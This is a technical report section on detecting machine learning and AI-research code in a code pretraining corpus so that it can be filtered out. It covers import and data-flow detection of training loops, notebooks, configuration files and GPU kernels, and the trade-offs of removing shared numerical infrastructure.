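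The main problem with searching by name or topic tag is that it misses many repositories, since someone who writes a training script for a private experiment has no reason to tag it. Ren and colleagues began NNBoM by searching for Python repositories with "pytorch" in their name or topic tags, and found 78,243. Morovati's team had earlier found 205,071 repositories that import PyTorch. Even if all 78,243 use PyTorch, that is only about 38% as many as the import search found. The real gap is probably wider, because PyTorch kept growing between the two searches.

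The labels are also somewhat unreliable. Ren and colleagues removed 22,246 of their 78,243 repositories. They dropped those with words like "tutorial" or "demo" in the name or description, those that defined no neural network class, and the bottom 5% on a score for activity and maintenance. The last group contained at most about 3,900 repositories, so at least 18,300 others, nearly a quarter of those labelled "pytorch", were apparently tutorials or demos, or contained no network of their own. Some of these would still be worth filtering out, such as a program that speeds up PyTorch training without defining a network.

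GitHub's dependency graph is a better starting point than tags, because it lists the public projects that depend on a given library. Widyasari, Yang and colleagues (2023) used it to collect the 572 projects in *NICHE*, all of which depend on Theano, PyTorch or TensorFlow and have at least 100 stars and 100 commits. They then spent about 123 hours labelling the projects by hand according to how well each was engineered. The 441 "engineered" projects mostly have things like tests, documentation and several active contributors, and the other 131 mostly lack them. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to recognise well-engineered projects rather than machine learning code. The developer of a filter could use all 572 as examples of machine learning code, but would have to find counterexamples elsewhere.

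*A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) describes a search that also used the dependency graph and excluded projects with fewer than 5,000 lines of Python to remove tutorials and toy projects. A training-data filter should not copy this exclusion, because the filter would then miss short fine-tuning scripts.

Combining keywords with imports gave the most encouraging result. Belias, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Smells in ML and Non-ML Python Projects*, searched GitHub for phrases such as "speech machine learning" and collected 1,221 projects. They kept the 158 that imported a machine learning library and met basic requirements for size and recent activity. Pairs of researchers then read each project's README, the introductory page of a repository, and looked at file names such as "train.py" if the README was unclear. They accepted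 150 of the 158 (95%) as machine learning projects.

This result differs from Morovati's 13% mostly because the two teams were looking for different things. Belias and colleagues chose to include coursework and other educational projects, and asked only whether a project was about machine learning. Their 95% is closer to what a broad filter would need, but it applies only to projects labeled as machine learning, which are the easy cases. A filter that required a matching keyword would miss most of the PyTorch code that has no such label.

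Even when a repository has a useful description, more evidence can help settle its grade. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) ran 41 searches for terms such as "gpt", "langchain" and "agent", then used each project's README, topic tags and dependencies together to confirm that it was language model software. Of the 159 projects they kept, 101 were tools or infrastructure and 58 were applications for end users. A developer trying to limit AI research would want to treat those two groups differently, but couldn't separate them by the word "gpt", which appears in both.

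Belias and colleagues also needed 150 projects without machine learning, and their selection process suggests how much an import check can miss. They searched for "server", "database" and "networking", applied the same basic requirements, and removed every project that imported a machine learning library, which left 194. Two researchers then read each project's README and source files to confirm that it had nothing to do with machine learning, and the team dropped another 36. Some of the 36 may have been dropped for other reasons, but if even half of them contained machine learning, the import check missed it in about 9% of the 194 projects.

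## What do training scripts, notebooks and configuration files add?

The import detector gives the plant app's web server and its training script the same score because both load and call PyTorch. But the script changes the network, while the server only runs it, and a filter can often detect this difference from the calls in the code. Notebooks and configuration files provide more clues, which help most when the code is ambiguous.

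### The training loop

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that usually start out random. Training adjusts them by repeating four steps, and Deng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference*, show how these look in PyTorch. First comes the forward pass, in which the program runs the network on some examples and gets its guesses. The program then computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the guesses were. Next, the call "loss.backward()" computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Finally, "optimizer.step()" nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest version of this update is:

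new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

If the learning rate is 0.001 and a parameter's gradient is 2, the parameter falls by 0.002. The program then moves on to the next examples.

The plant app's training script, as shown earlier, stopped just before this loop. It might continue like this:

```
measure = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
for pictures, names in photos:
    guesses = model(pictures)
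    error = measure(guesses, names)
    optimiser.zero_grad()
    error.backward()
    optimiser.step()
```

(The "zero_grad" line clears the gradient left over from the previous round.) A text search for "loss.backward" finds nothing here, because the programmer called the loss "error". Searching for just ".backward(" and ".step(" does find the loop, but it also finds this program for a toy robot:

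```
robot = Walker(port=3)
for wall in sensor:
    robot.backward()
    robot.step()
```

Data flow analysis tells the two apart by tracing each value back to its origin, without running the program. In the training script it finds:

| Name | Origin |
|---|---|
| error | measure(guesses, names), where "measure" is PyTorch's CrossEntropyLoss |
| guesses | model(pictures) |
| model | torch.nn.Linear |
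| optimiser | torch.optim.AdamW, which received the parameters of "model" |

The optimiser therefore trains the network, because it updates the same network that produced the error. In the other program, "robot" traces back to a Walker object from a robotics library, and the code involves no network or loss. Renaming all the variables in either program wouldn't change the result.

*Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for finding mistakes in machine learning code, such as training on badly scaled data. The tool first simplifies the program by copying the bodies of the programmer's own functions into the main code, writing out loops over fixed lists, splitting long chained statements and replacing aliases with full names. It then records every assignment as a name, a line number and a value, so that any later use of the name can be traced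 to the most recent assignment.

The tool mostly covers pandas and scikit-learn, though, and the team left PyTorch networks for future work because PyTorch classes store internal values that are harder to trace. A filter's developer would have to add PyTorch support, the part that matters most for AI research. Large projects are also harder to trace because they may define the network in one file, create the optimiser in a second and run the training loop in a third. When the filter can't connect these steps, it could use weaker evidence, such as "backward" and "step" calls inside the same loop in a file that imports PyTorch.

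Tracing values takes more computation than reading imports, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports about 56 million Python files in its full training set. It would make sense to run the import check first and trace values only in the repositories that pass.

### When a library hides the loop

Many training scripts contain no visible loop. Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations*, reproduce a Keras program that learns to tell apples from oranges. The program defines the network's layers, then specifies a loss function and an optimiser in a call to "compile". When it calls "fit", Keras computes the gradients and updates the parameters internally. The Transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a similar trainer class, and a short script for fine-tuning a language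 model may do all its training in the line "trainer.train()". A filter that required "backward" and "step" would miss such scripts. It would also miss code in JAX, where programmers compute gradients with "jax.grad".

A detector can search for a list of training calls, but the list has to use full names because Keras and scikit-learn both have a method called "fit". In Meijer and colleagues' main example, "fit" trains a scikit-learn classifier on two columns of a table, which is ordinary statistics. Tracing the object back to its library shows which "fit" the code calls.

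NeuraLint, a tool by Nikanjam and colleagues, translates a program into a description that doesn't depend on the library and consists of an architecture, a learner (which includes the loss function and the optimiser) and data. A more general filter could look for these parts instead of the four steps. NeuraLint had 100% precision and 70.5% recall at finding faults in programs already known to be deep learning. Those figures don't measure how often it would recognise such a program among ordinary software.

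Even a perfect detector of training code would miss some important code, such as inference engines, which never update parameters, and programs that clean text for pretraining, which may never load a model. Other methods would have to find these.

### What a notebook file contains

Jupyter stores each notebook as JSON, a text format for lists and labelled values. Källén, Sigvardsson and Wrigstad (2021) describe a notebook as a sequence of cells containing text or code, along with any output the code produced. Each notebook uses a kernel, which determines its programming language. About 2.4 million GitHub repositories used notebooks in 2025, 75% more than the year before, according to GitHub figures cited in Lacroix, Precioso and colleagues (2026), *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures*.

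A filter can read these files without running them, which helps because old notebooks rarely run. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) installed the required libraries for 10,388 notebooks, but only 1,203 of them ran without errors. A notebook's saved outputs are usually the best available record of what the code did. If a cell's output is a column of steadily falling losses, the author almost certainly trained a model, even if a trainer class hides the loop. A heading in a text cell, such as "Fine-tuning on customer emails", also makes the purpose plain, although the author may never have done the fine-tuning.

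Much of this evidence disappears when developers convert notebooks for training. *StarCoder* (2023) describes two conversions. One turns the notebook into a script, and the other keeps text, code and output in order but merges neighbouring code cells and saves only the last one's output. The StarCoder 2 team used both again, producing 4 million scripts and 4.6 million structured notebooks. A filter that removed only one version of a notebook could therefore leave the other in the corpus. The team also added notebooks from Kaggle, a data science competition site, but these had no outputs. Altogether, notebooks supplied about 3.6% of the unique tokens for the largest StarCoder 2 model.

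Other teams have kept only one form of each notebook. *OpenCoder* (2024) dropped the scripts because they were often badly written and mostly repeated the structured versions. *MidTool* (2026) converts notebooks to Python text. In *Natural Language-Guided Programming* (2021), the conversion tool turned text cells into comments, which at least preserves the headings. The safest course is to examine each notebook before conversion and apply its label to every version.

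Some notebooks are also mislabelled as Python files. *Llemma* (2023), a paper on a language model for mathematics, excluded Python files beginning with "{" because they were actually notebooks or other JSON files. A filter that parsed such a notebook as Python would find no imports, because the notebook's code is stored as quoted text.

Copying is a bigger problem, because deleting one notebook will often leave its code in the corpus unless the filter also catches the copies. Källén and colleagues studied 2.7 million notebooks from GitHub and found that more than 70% of the code snippets were exact copies of other snippets. About half of the notebooks had no unique snippets.

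### Which libraries notebooks import

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) extracted the imports from 5,357,315 Kaggle notebooks. The most common libraries were pandas (for tables), NumPy (for numerical arrays) and Matplotlib (for charts). All three suggest some kind of data analysis, but an economist plotting unemployment figures may use the same libraries as someone training a neural network.

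Bönisch and Losaria ranked training libraries separately. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, which mostly build collections of decision trees and are popular for making predictions from tables, came first. Scikit-learn and TensorFlow followed, with Keras and PyTorch also prominent, and PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow since late 2023. The exact order is doubtful because they counted only imports of whole libraries, not of their parts. They warn that this undercounts Matplotlib. It probably undercounts scikit-learn and PyTorch too, since programmers often write imports like "import torch.nn".

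We can measure how useful a clue is by dividing how common it is in machine learning code by how common it is elsewhere:

strength = share of machine learning items with the clue / share of other items with the clue

Suppose 90% of machine learning notebooks import pandas, and so do 75% of other notebooks. The strength of this evidence is 90/75, or 1.2, so finding pandas barely raises the probability that a notebook contains machine learning code. If 60% of machine learning notebooks import a deep learning framework and only 2% of other notebooks do, the strength is 60/2, or 30.

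Nobody seems to have published the share of notebooks that import at least one machine learning framework, and it can't be worked out from the rankings and totals that Bönisch and Losaria give. Raghunandan, Roy and colleagues come closest in *Code Code Evolution* (2022). They searched a random sample of 59,887 notebooks from GitHub in 2019 for imports and calls from seven libraries, including pandas and NumPy as well as PyTorch and TensorFlow. The check eliminated 35,692 notebooks, so at most about 40% passed. Many of those presumably used only the data analysis libraries, so the share importing PyTorch or TensorFlow was probably well below 40%. It may be higher now, and is probably higher on Kaggle.

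Individual functions give more detail than imports, but lists of functions go out of date. Lacroix and colleagues re-examined a study that had used a list of about 400 functions to sort each instruction in 105 Kaggle notebooks into a stage, such as data preparation or training. The list covered only 31% of the instructions. It also contained 18 conflicting entries, where one function name belonged to two stages, and it classified a progress bar as modelling. One of the notebooks wasn't a machine learning project.

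The low coverage matters less for a filter than for a study of how people work, because a filter needs to recognise only one training call in a notebook. The conflicting names are a better reason for caution and another reason to trace each function to its library.

Lacroix and colleagues also describe a learned classifier that assigns whole cells to stages. Its average F1 score was 0.71, but it scored only 0.29 on cells that use a model to make predictions, so it would be poor at distinguishing inference from training.

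### Configuration files

When a library hides the training loop, the details of a project often end up in a configuration file. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, list the settings that NVIDIA used to continue training two of its language models. They include the learning rate, the length of the warm-up (the period at the start when the learning rate rises), and how the work was divided among processors. A configuration file for a similar run would contain the same sort of information, perhaps under names like these:

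| Setting | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| hidden_size, num_layers, num_attention_heads | A neural network, though perhaps one somebody downloaded |
| learning_rate, warmup_steps, weight_decay | Training |
| tensor_parallel_size, expert_parallel_size | A large model split across processors, for training or inference |
| batch_size | Training, or a program that sends emails in batches |
| epoch | Training, or a date stored as a number of seconds |
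| layers | A network, a map or an image editor |
| optimizer | Training, or a tool that makes web pages load faster |

The first three rows are fairly reliable signs of machine learning, but only the second points clearly to training. Models on Hugging Face usually come with a file that gives their hidden size and number of layers, so an app that only runs a model may include that file. The last four rows are weak evidence on their own and depend on what appears near them, so a batch size next to a warm-up setting is much better evidence than one next to an email address.

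Configuration files can also show the scale of training, which code often doesn't. For example, a setting that splits a model across 64 processors, as NVIDIA did for the larger of its two models, probably isn't a student's. Configuration files won't contain these numbers if people enter them in the command that starts the program.

A special effort to delete configuration files would achieve little, because developers already discard most of them. These files are usually in JSON or YAML, formats that also hold huge amounts of plain data. The StarCoder team's filters on file size and content removed 98% of the JSON and 90% of the YAML by volume. The team then cut each to 1 GB, and together they made up about 0.25% of the training data. For The Stack v2, developers removed JSON and YAML files of more than 512 lines and reduced such data formats further by sampling. Singhal and colleagues left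 configuration languages out of their repository data, but a fifth of their training mix repeated earlier pretraining data, which may contain some configuration files.

A short training configuration could still pass the size limits, and a filter should delete it along with the script that uses it. But these files are more useful as evidence about a repository, provided the filter reads them before the rest of the pipeline removes them.

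### From files to a repository and back

The filter can combine its evidence by multiplying the odds that a repository is an AI project by the strength of each piece of evidence. GitHub's figure of 0.7%, used as a rough base rate, gives starting odds of about 1 to 142. If a traced training loop has a strength of 500, finding one raises the odds to about 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 78%. If a configuration file with a learning rate and a warm-up has a strength of 20, finding one as well raises the odds to about 70 to 1, or nearly 99%.

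This arithmetic is valid only if the clues are independent, and they usually aren't. Somebody who writes a training loop is likely to write a configuration file for it, so counting both at full weight overstates the evidence. Ten copies of one notebook shouldn't count as ten clues. A simple precaution is to count only the strongest clue of each kind and then check the resulting probabilities against hand-labelled repositories.

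The filter then needs a rule for applying the repository's label to its files. The Stack v2 used such a rule for licences. Nearly 97% of its repositories had no licence recorded for the whole repository, so the team searched for licences in files such as READMEs and applied each one to every file under the same folder path. This is reasonable for licences, which people write to cover whole folders, but it could mislabel files in a machine learning repository, where machine learning code often shares a folder with other files.

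Consider a repository for a bicycle hire service. Of its 50 files, 42 run the website, and the other eight are in a folder called "forecast", which predicts demand. Four of the eight are machine learning code, namely a training script, a network definition, a data loader and a configuration file. The rest are a program that downloads weather reports, another that converts dates, and a test for each. The training script imports the network definition, the data loader and the date converter, and the website also uses the date converter. The filter could pass the label on in several ways:

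| Rule | Files deleted | Innocent files deleted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole repository | 50 | 46 | 8% | 100% |
| Delete everything in the training script's folder | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Delete the script and what it imports, except files the website also uses | 3 | 0 | 100% | 75% |

The folder rule deletes the weather and date programs, even though they are good examples of ordinary Python. Following the imports keeps them but misses the configuration file, because the script opens that file by name instead of importing it. The filter could find the file by searching the script for the names of other files in the repository.

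Following imports works only if the files import one another. Singhal and colleagues mapped the imports in repositories across 14 programming languages and found that many were collections of scripts, exercises or snippets with no such links. They kept a repository only if at least 20% of its code files imported another file in it (10% for Ruby, where imports are harder to detect). In an unlinked collection, the filter has to classify each file mainly by its own contents, or it could exclude a student's whole folder of twenty programming exercises because one of them trains a small network.

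## Can GPU kernels and numerical software be told apart from machine learning?

Most of the clues so far come from Python code that loads a machine learning framework. But the heavy arithmetic inside frameworks and inference engines happens in GPU kernels, small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), and many kernels load no framework. A filter can find kernels fairly easily, but telling what a kernel is for is much harder, because people also write them for weather models, medical scanners and video editors.

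### Finding the kernels

A GPU runs many copies of the same short function at once, each on a different piece of the data. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* gives the example of adding two lists of 1,024 numbers. The main program, which runs on the CPU, starts four blocks of 256 threads. Each thread uses its block number and its position in the block to find which pair of numbers to add.

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, and it extends the C++ language. This simple CUDA kernel multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), with one thread for each number in the answer:

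```
__global__ void multiply(float* A, float* B, float* C,
                         int m, int k, int n) {
    int row = blockIdx.y * blockDim.y + threadIdx.y;
    int col = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (row >= m || col >= n) return;
    float total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < k; i++)
        total += A[row * k + i] * B[i * n + col];
    C[row * n + col] = total;
}

multiply<<<grid, block>>>(A, B, C, m, k, n);
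```

The word `__global__` marks the function as a kernel, and the triple angle brackets in the last line launch it with a chosen number of blocks and threads. AMD's equivalent, HIP, uses the same marker and brackets, according to AMD's *HIP C++ language extensions*, but its functions for tasks such as reserving memory have different names. Triton is a newer language for writing kernels in Python.

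| Language | Usual file endings | Signs in the code |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | .cu, .cuh | `__global__`, `<<< >>>`, `cudaMalloc` |
| HIP | .hip, .hip.cpp | `__global__`, `<<< >>>`, `hipMalloc`, `hipLaunchKernelGGL` |
| Triton | .py | `@triton.jit` above a function, and a launch such as `multiply[grid](...)` |

The code in a file is a better guide to whether it is GPU software than the file's name. Kitware's *HIP language support lacking compile_commands.json support*, a bug report for the build tool CMake, notes that the HIP porting guide recommends the ending .hip.cpp, which CMake treats as ordinary C++. GitHub's language labels for whole repositories are even less reliable. For *Characterizing and Detecting CUDA Program Bugs*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) searched GitHub for "CUDA", found more than 12,000 projects, and chose four popular ones. GitHub listed none of the four as mainly CUDA,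 so the team added a fifth project that had the label.

Wu and colleagues found code changes involving CUDA by searching for the markers `__global__` and `__device__`, function calls beginning with "cuda", and exactly three opening angle brackets (`<<<`), then checking the matches by hand. A filter that copied these rules should look for the brackets only in C++ and CUDA files, because shell scripts also use them to pass text to a command. Searching for the word "kernel" would match too much unrelated code to be useful, since it also means the core of an operating system, the process that runs a notebook's code, and a type of function in statistics.

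Even a genuine marker doesn't prove that the kernel does anything useful. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Triton kernels and found that checking its answers for `@triton.jit` was not enough, because models could write a dummy kernel that only copied data and leave the real multiplication to PyTorch. The team added rules to detect this, plus an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to assess the code).

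### One kernel in three programs

The matrix kernel above could appear, unchanged, in programs with nothing else in common:

| Program | Matrix A | Matrix B | Code nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | Fixed weights for calculating how steeply pressure changes | Pressures at points in the fluid | Meshes, time steps, viscosity |
| Linear algebra library | Whatever the user supplies | Whatever the user supplies | Versions for other number formats, tests |
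| Language model | Numbers that represent the text so far | Parameters learned in training | Attention, tokenisers, saved models |

To tell whether a GPU kernel is used for machine learning, a filter has to examine the code that calls it. In a language model, the filter could trace one of the kernel's input matrices back to a file of saved parameters. In a fluid simulation, it could trace an input matrix back to a formula for pressure gradients. A kernel library is harder to classify because most of the programs that call it are in other people's repositories, and some of them train neural networks while others are used to design bridges.

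Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, did this kind of tracing in AMD's linear algebra libraries, rocBLAS and rocSOLVER. They started from the functions that users call and followed the calls down to the kernels. To avoid logging and testing code, they wrote separate lists for each library of what to follow and what to skip. Writing these lists by hand is reasonable for a few important libraries but not for millions of repositories.

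### Operations that suggest a purpose

Some operations are much better evidence of machine learning than matrix multiplication is. The operations in the first four rows of this table are fairly strong evidence, and those in the last three are not.

| Operation | What it does | Use outside machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Mixes information from different parts of a text, using calculated weights | Very little |
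| Layer normalisation | Gives a layer's outputs a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift | Statisticians standardise data too, but without the learned part |
| Optimiser update | Adjusts parameters using gradients, often with running averages of past gradients | Fitting physical models to measurements |
| 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic | Saves time and memory by using very imprecise numbers | Rare, because most simulations need more precision |
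| Reduction | Combines many numbers into one, such as a total or maximum | Almost everywhere |
| Fourier transform | Splits a signal into frequencies | Audio, medical imaging, fluid simulation |
| Sparse solver | Solves equations whose matrix is mostly zeros | Structural engineering, circuit design |

Attention is distinctive because of the order of its steps. The usual formula is:

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

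*Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices that the model calculates from the text, and *d* is the number of columns in *Q* and *K*. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention kernel does a matrix multiplication, finds the maximum of each row, takes exponentials, divides by their total, and does another matrix multiplication. Each step is common in numerical software, but the whole sequence rarely appears outside neural networks. A detector that follows the data from step to step could find it even if the programmer called the matrices "x", "y" and "z".

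The operations attached to a matrix multiplication can also show what it is for. The kernel in Triton's *Matrix Multiplication* tutorial multiplies 16-bit numbers, sums the products in 32 bits, and can then apply a "leaky ReLU", which shrinks negative numbers to a hundredth of their size. A multiplication followed by a leaky ReLU almost certainly belongs to a neural network. But the tutorial imports PyTorch only to create the matrices, launch the kernel and check the answers. A physicist who copied the kernel and deleted the leaky ReLU would probably keep that import, and an import check would wrongly flag the file.

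### Public collections of kernels

Testing these rules requires many real kernels. Researchers have gathered several large collections, mostly to make kernels faster or to train models to write them, but their collection methods often remove the evidence a filter needs.

*LS-CAT* (2021) measures the speed of kernels from GitHub. Only three of 100 random repositories compiled without extra work, so it extracts each kernel from its project and generates a small program to run it. *From Large to Small* (2025) also extracts kernels from their projects. It first discards files that load the project's own header files or outside CUDA libraries, including cuDNN and cuBLAS. A language model then extracts the kernels from the remaining files and fills in missing definitions. This filtering saves money on language model calls, but it also removes files that load cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for deep neural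 networks, which is one of the best signs of machine learning in a CUDA file.

*CASS* (2025) describes downloading the 200 repositories with the most CUDA files in The Stack v2 and keeping their folders intact to preserve more context. This improved compilation success by 23.7% compared with collecting isolated files. After removing very long or short files, trivial examples and files that defined no kernel, the team had 24,000 samples. A filter developer could label the 200 repositories by purpose in a week or two, but repositories with so much CUDA are not typical.

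KernelBook, by Sahan Paliskara and Mark Saroufim, contains about 18,000 PyTorch programs, each paired with equivalent Triton code. According to its Hugging Face page, they took PyTorch repositories from The Stack v1, an earlier version of the code collection, and split them into individual neural network classes. They wrote tests for the classes and dropped any they couldn't test. PyTorch's compiler then produced the Triton code. Because every example began as a PyTorch class, KernelBook can be used to test whether a detector recognises that compiler's output, but not whether the detector confuses machine learning with fluid dynamics code.

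Liu and colleagues' collection contains 62,153 HIP kernels and 39,893 Triton kernels from several sources, but about 73% of it derives from KernelBook. That share consists of 18,000 Triton kernels, 22,397 HIP kernels that are multiple versions of 5,910 programs, and 34,368 HIP kernels that are attempts to speed up those versions. Testing a detector on the collection would therefore mostly repeat the same neural network classes.

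The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) lists many more sources, including 14 libraries of high-performance kernels. Eight of these have names or descriptions that mention attention, transformers or language models. They include FlashAttention and Liger-Kernel, which speeds up language model training. A developer can put these repositories on a removal list, as with PyTorch. CUTLASS, a set of CUDA templates for matrix operations, is a less clear case. The survey also describes ParEval, a test with 420 parallel programming tasks from 12 areas of computing, which would be a good place to look for counterexamples.

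### Kernels written by a compiler

Filters will increasingly have to classify compiler-generated kernels. When a PyTorch user calls "torch.compile" on a network, the compiler combines several operations into new kernels. In KernelBook, the shortest PyTorch program has 208 characters, while the shortest original compiler output has about 4,500. Even a class that only adds up its inputs becomes several thousand characters of imports, memory checks and launch code.

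Unedited compiler output is easy to detect. The KernelBook examples import from "torch._inductor", the part of PyTorch that contains the compiler, and the original versions begin with a comment such as "AOT ID: ['0_forward']" or "AOT ID: ['0_inference']". In the sample rows on Hugging Face, "forward" seems to appear for classes that have trainable parameters and "inference" for classes that have none. If that holds more generally, the comment is a useful hint about whether the original program could be trained.

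These signs identify the compiler but not the purpose of the program. One KernelBook class calculates a property of the angle formed by three atoms. It comes from a chemistry package that uses neural networks, but the formula is ordinary chemistry. Its compiled version has the same imports and comment as that of a class that adds up its inputs. A detector would therefore have to examine the operations or find the original Python.

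People can also remove the signs that a compiler generated the code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTriton*, used a language model to tidy up compiler output for training data by adding comments, removing unnecessary decorators (labels above functions) and giving variables meaningful names. A detector that relied on patterns typical of compiler output would miss such code, although the new names may be a better clue to the kernel's purpose than the old ones.

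### Scientific programs that use JAX or PyTorch

Many scientists use machine learning frameworks for automatic differentiation, which calculates how a program's output changes when its inputs change slightly. That is how a framework gets the gradients to train a network, but it works equally well on a simulation. This program finds the angle at which to throw a ball so that it lands on a target:

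```
import jax

def miss(angle):
    return (landing_point(angle, speed=12) - target) ** 2

slope = jax.grad(miss)
for attempt in range(200):
    angle = angle - 0.001 * slope(angle)
```

The program's only "parameter" is the angle of a throw, and none of its code would help anyone train a language model. But it imports JAX and follows the same four steps as a training loop, and data flow analysis would confirm that the steps are properly connected.

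The best way to tell numerical software from machine learning is to check which values the program adjusts. If they belong to network layers, the program trains a network, but if they represent an angle, the stiffness of a spring or the shape of a wing, it probably doesn't. Words such as "mesh", "boundary" and "viscosity" are weaker evidence that a program isn't machine learning, since a scientist may train a network to replace a slow part of a simulation. In that case the filter could remove the training script and keep the rest of the simulation.

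### Compilers, communication libraries, schedulers and statistics

Array compilers turn operations on whole tables of numbers into fast code for a particular chip. They show several signs of machine learning at once, including matrix multiplication, generated kernels and sometimes test files full of neural networks. The inputs a compiler accepts are a better guide to its purpose. Halide, which Yu and colleagues mention alongside TVM, began as a language for image processing, while TVM mainly compiles trained neural networks. XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, would compile both the ball program and a large language model, so its purpose is mixed.

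Communication libraries move data between processors. One of their most important operations, "all-reduce", adds up numbers from every processor and gives each processor the total. Distributed training uses all-reduce to combine gradients, so a filter may treat it as a sign of large-scale pretraining. Weather models also use it, for example to check that the total amount of water in the simulated atmosphere stays the same. To tell these uses apart, the filter has to trace what a program is adding up. That works for programs that call a communication library, but not for the library itself, because its code doesn't show what the numbers represent.

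A cluster scheduler such as Slurm decides which jobs run on which machines. It is not machine learning software, because it would handle a climate simulation the same way as a training run. However, its code and manuals are full of GPU counts, and its examples may launch a file called "train.py". A script that asks Slurm for 512 GPUs should get the label of the program it starts. Exceptions include a scheduler that restarts failed training runs from the last saved version of the model, which is much closer to pretraining code.

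The filter can mistake statistics packages for machine learning, mostly because statisticians also use terms like "fit", "predict", "loss" and "optimizer". Checking imports can cause the same mistake. PyMC, a package for Bayesian statistics, used to run on the deep learning library Theano, so any import list that includes Theano would flag PyMC's older versions. Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values nearby suggest ordinary statistics. Even without them, the graded list gives classical statistics a low grade, so a narrow filter could ignore these packages unless it also found a neural network.

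The accuracy figures quoted so far are very weak evidence of how often a filter would make these mistakes. Belias and colleagues' examples of projects without machine learning, for instance, came from searches for server, database and networking software, which rarely contains gradients or GPU kernels. A low average false alarm rate could also hide a high rate for scientific code. Suppose a corpus has 98,000 repositories without machine learning, of which 2,000 are scientific. If a filter wrongly flags 30% of the scientific ones and 0.4% of the rest, it flags 984 in total, and its overall false alarm rate is only about 1%. A developer should therefore measure the rate for scientific code separately, on a few hundred hand-labelled projects.

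### Removing or keeping shared infrastructure

Better detection can't settle what to do with software that serves both machine learning and other numerical work, such as weather modeling. The developer has to choose whether to remove it, including the code that weather models use, or keep it and accept that the model being trained will learn some skills useful for AI research.

The case for removing kernels starts with their importance. Yu and colleagues argue that the speed and cost of AI systems often depend more on kernel quality than on the chips' theoretical speed. A model that writes better kernels could therefore make the next training run cheaper. They also say high-performance kernels are scarce in existing training data, so deleting the few good examples might noticeably weaken a model.

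Deletion would also remove very little data, at least for Triton. Liu and colleagues mention about 13,000 candidate samples from The Stack v2, of which 2,269 passed their filters for quality and difficulty. If the 13,000 are roughly all the Triton files in the collection, there is about one for every 4,300 Python files in StarCoder 2's full training set. There is far more CUDA, and much more of it is unrelated to AI.

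The strongest reason to keep shared infrastructure is that so much other work depends on it. A model that has never seen a communication library or a fast matrix multiplication would probably be a poor assistant for climate scientists and engineers. (Whether it would also get worse at programming in general is a separate question.)

Removal may also be easy to reverse for anyone who can train the model further. Li and colleagues took a small model that solved under 3% of one set of real-world Triton tasks and trained it on 14,102 examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 6,302. It became about as good at Triton as much larger models of the time. The two stages took roughly 640 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford. Part of the training data came from PyTorch's compiler, so deleting every Triton file from GitHub would not prevent someone from producing more. This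 objection is much weaker for a model whose developer keeps the parameters private, since outsiders can't freely retrain it.

Removing only specialised machine learning kernels and keeping general tools seems the better starting point. This filter would delete FlashAttention and Liger-Kernel but keep rocSOLVER, Slurm and ordinary matrix multiplication. A capable model would still have most of what it needs to write an attention kernel, which is basically two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them. That is a serious weakness if the developer is mainly worried about a model making AI training more efficient.

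To test how much the shared tools matter, a developer could train two small models, one on data that excludes all of the shared tools and one on data that excludes only the specialised kernels. Both would then take ParEval, which tests scientific and parallel computing, and KernelBench, which has 250 tasks that involve turning PyTorch programs into fast kernels. If the first model did much worse than the second on KernelBench but about as well on ParEval, removing the shared tools would be worth considering. If it were equally far behind on both, removing them would have harmed the model's ability in scientific computing as well as in AI research.

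## How accurate are learned classifiers?

The rules described so far require someone to choose each clue and its weight. A learned classifier is a model that learns both from labelled examples. It could be most useful where no single clue is enough to classify a repository, as with a scientific simulation that imports JAX.

Nobody appears to have published accuracy figures for a classifier trained to find machine learning code in a pretraining corpus. The closest evidence comes from studies that sort repositories by purpose, score files for quality, or look for particular techniques in AI projects. In recent studies, language models usually agree with human labels on about 80% to 93% of items. This agreement is high enough for spotting trends, but a filter needs far fewer false positives because AI projects make up only about 0.7% of GitHub.

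### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest classifiers count words or short strings of characters. They usually give rare terms more weight, with a formula called TF-IDF:

weight = count in this file × log(total files / files containing the term)

Suppose a corpus has a million files, of which 500,000 contain "import" and 1,000 contain "warmup_steps". Each "import" in a file then adds about 0.7 to that term's value, and each "warmup_steps" adds about 6.9. Training sets whether each term counts for or against machine learning, and by how much. The trained classifier runs quickly on an ordinary processor, and a developer can see which terms matter most.

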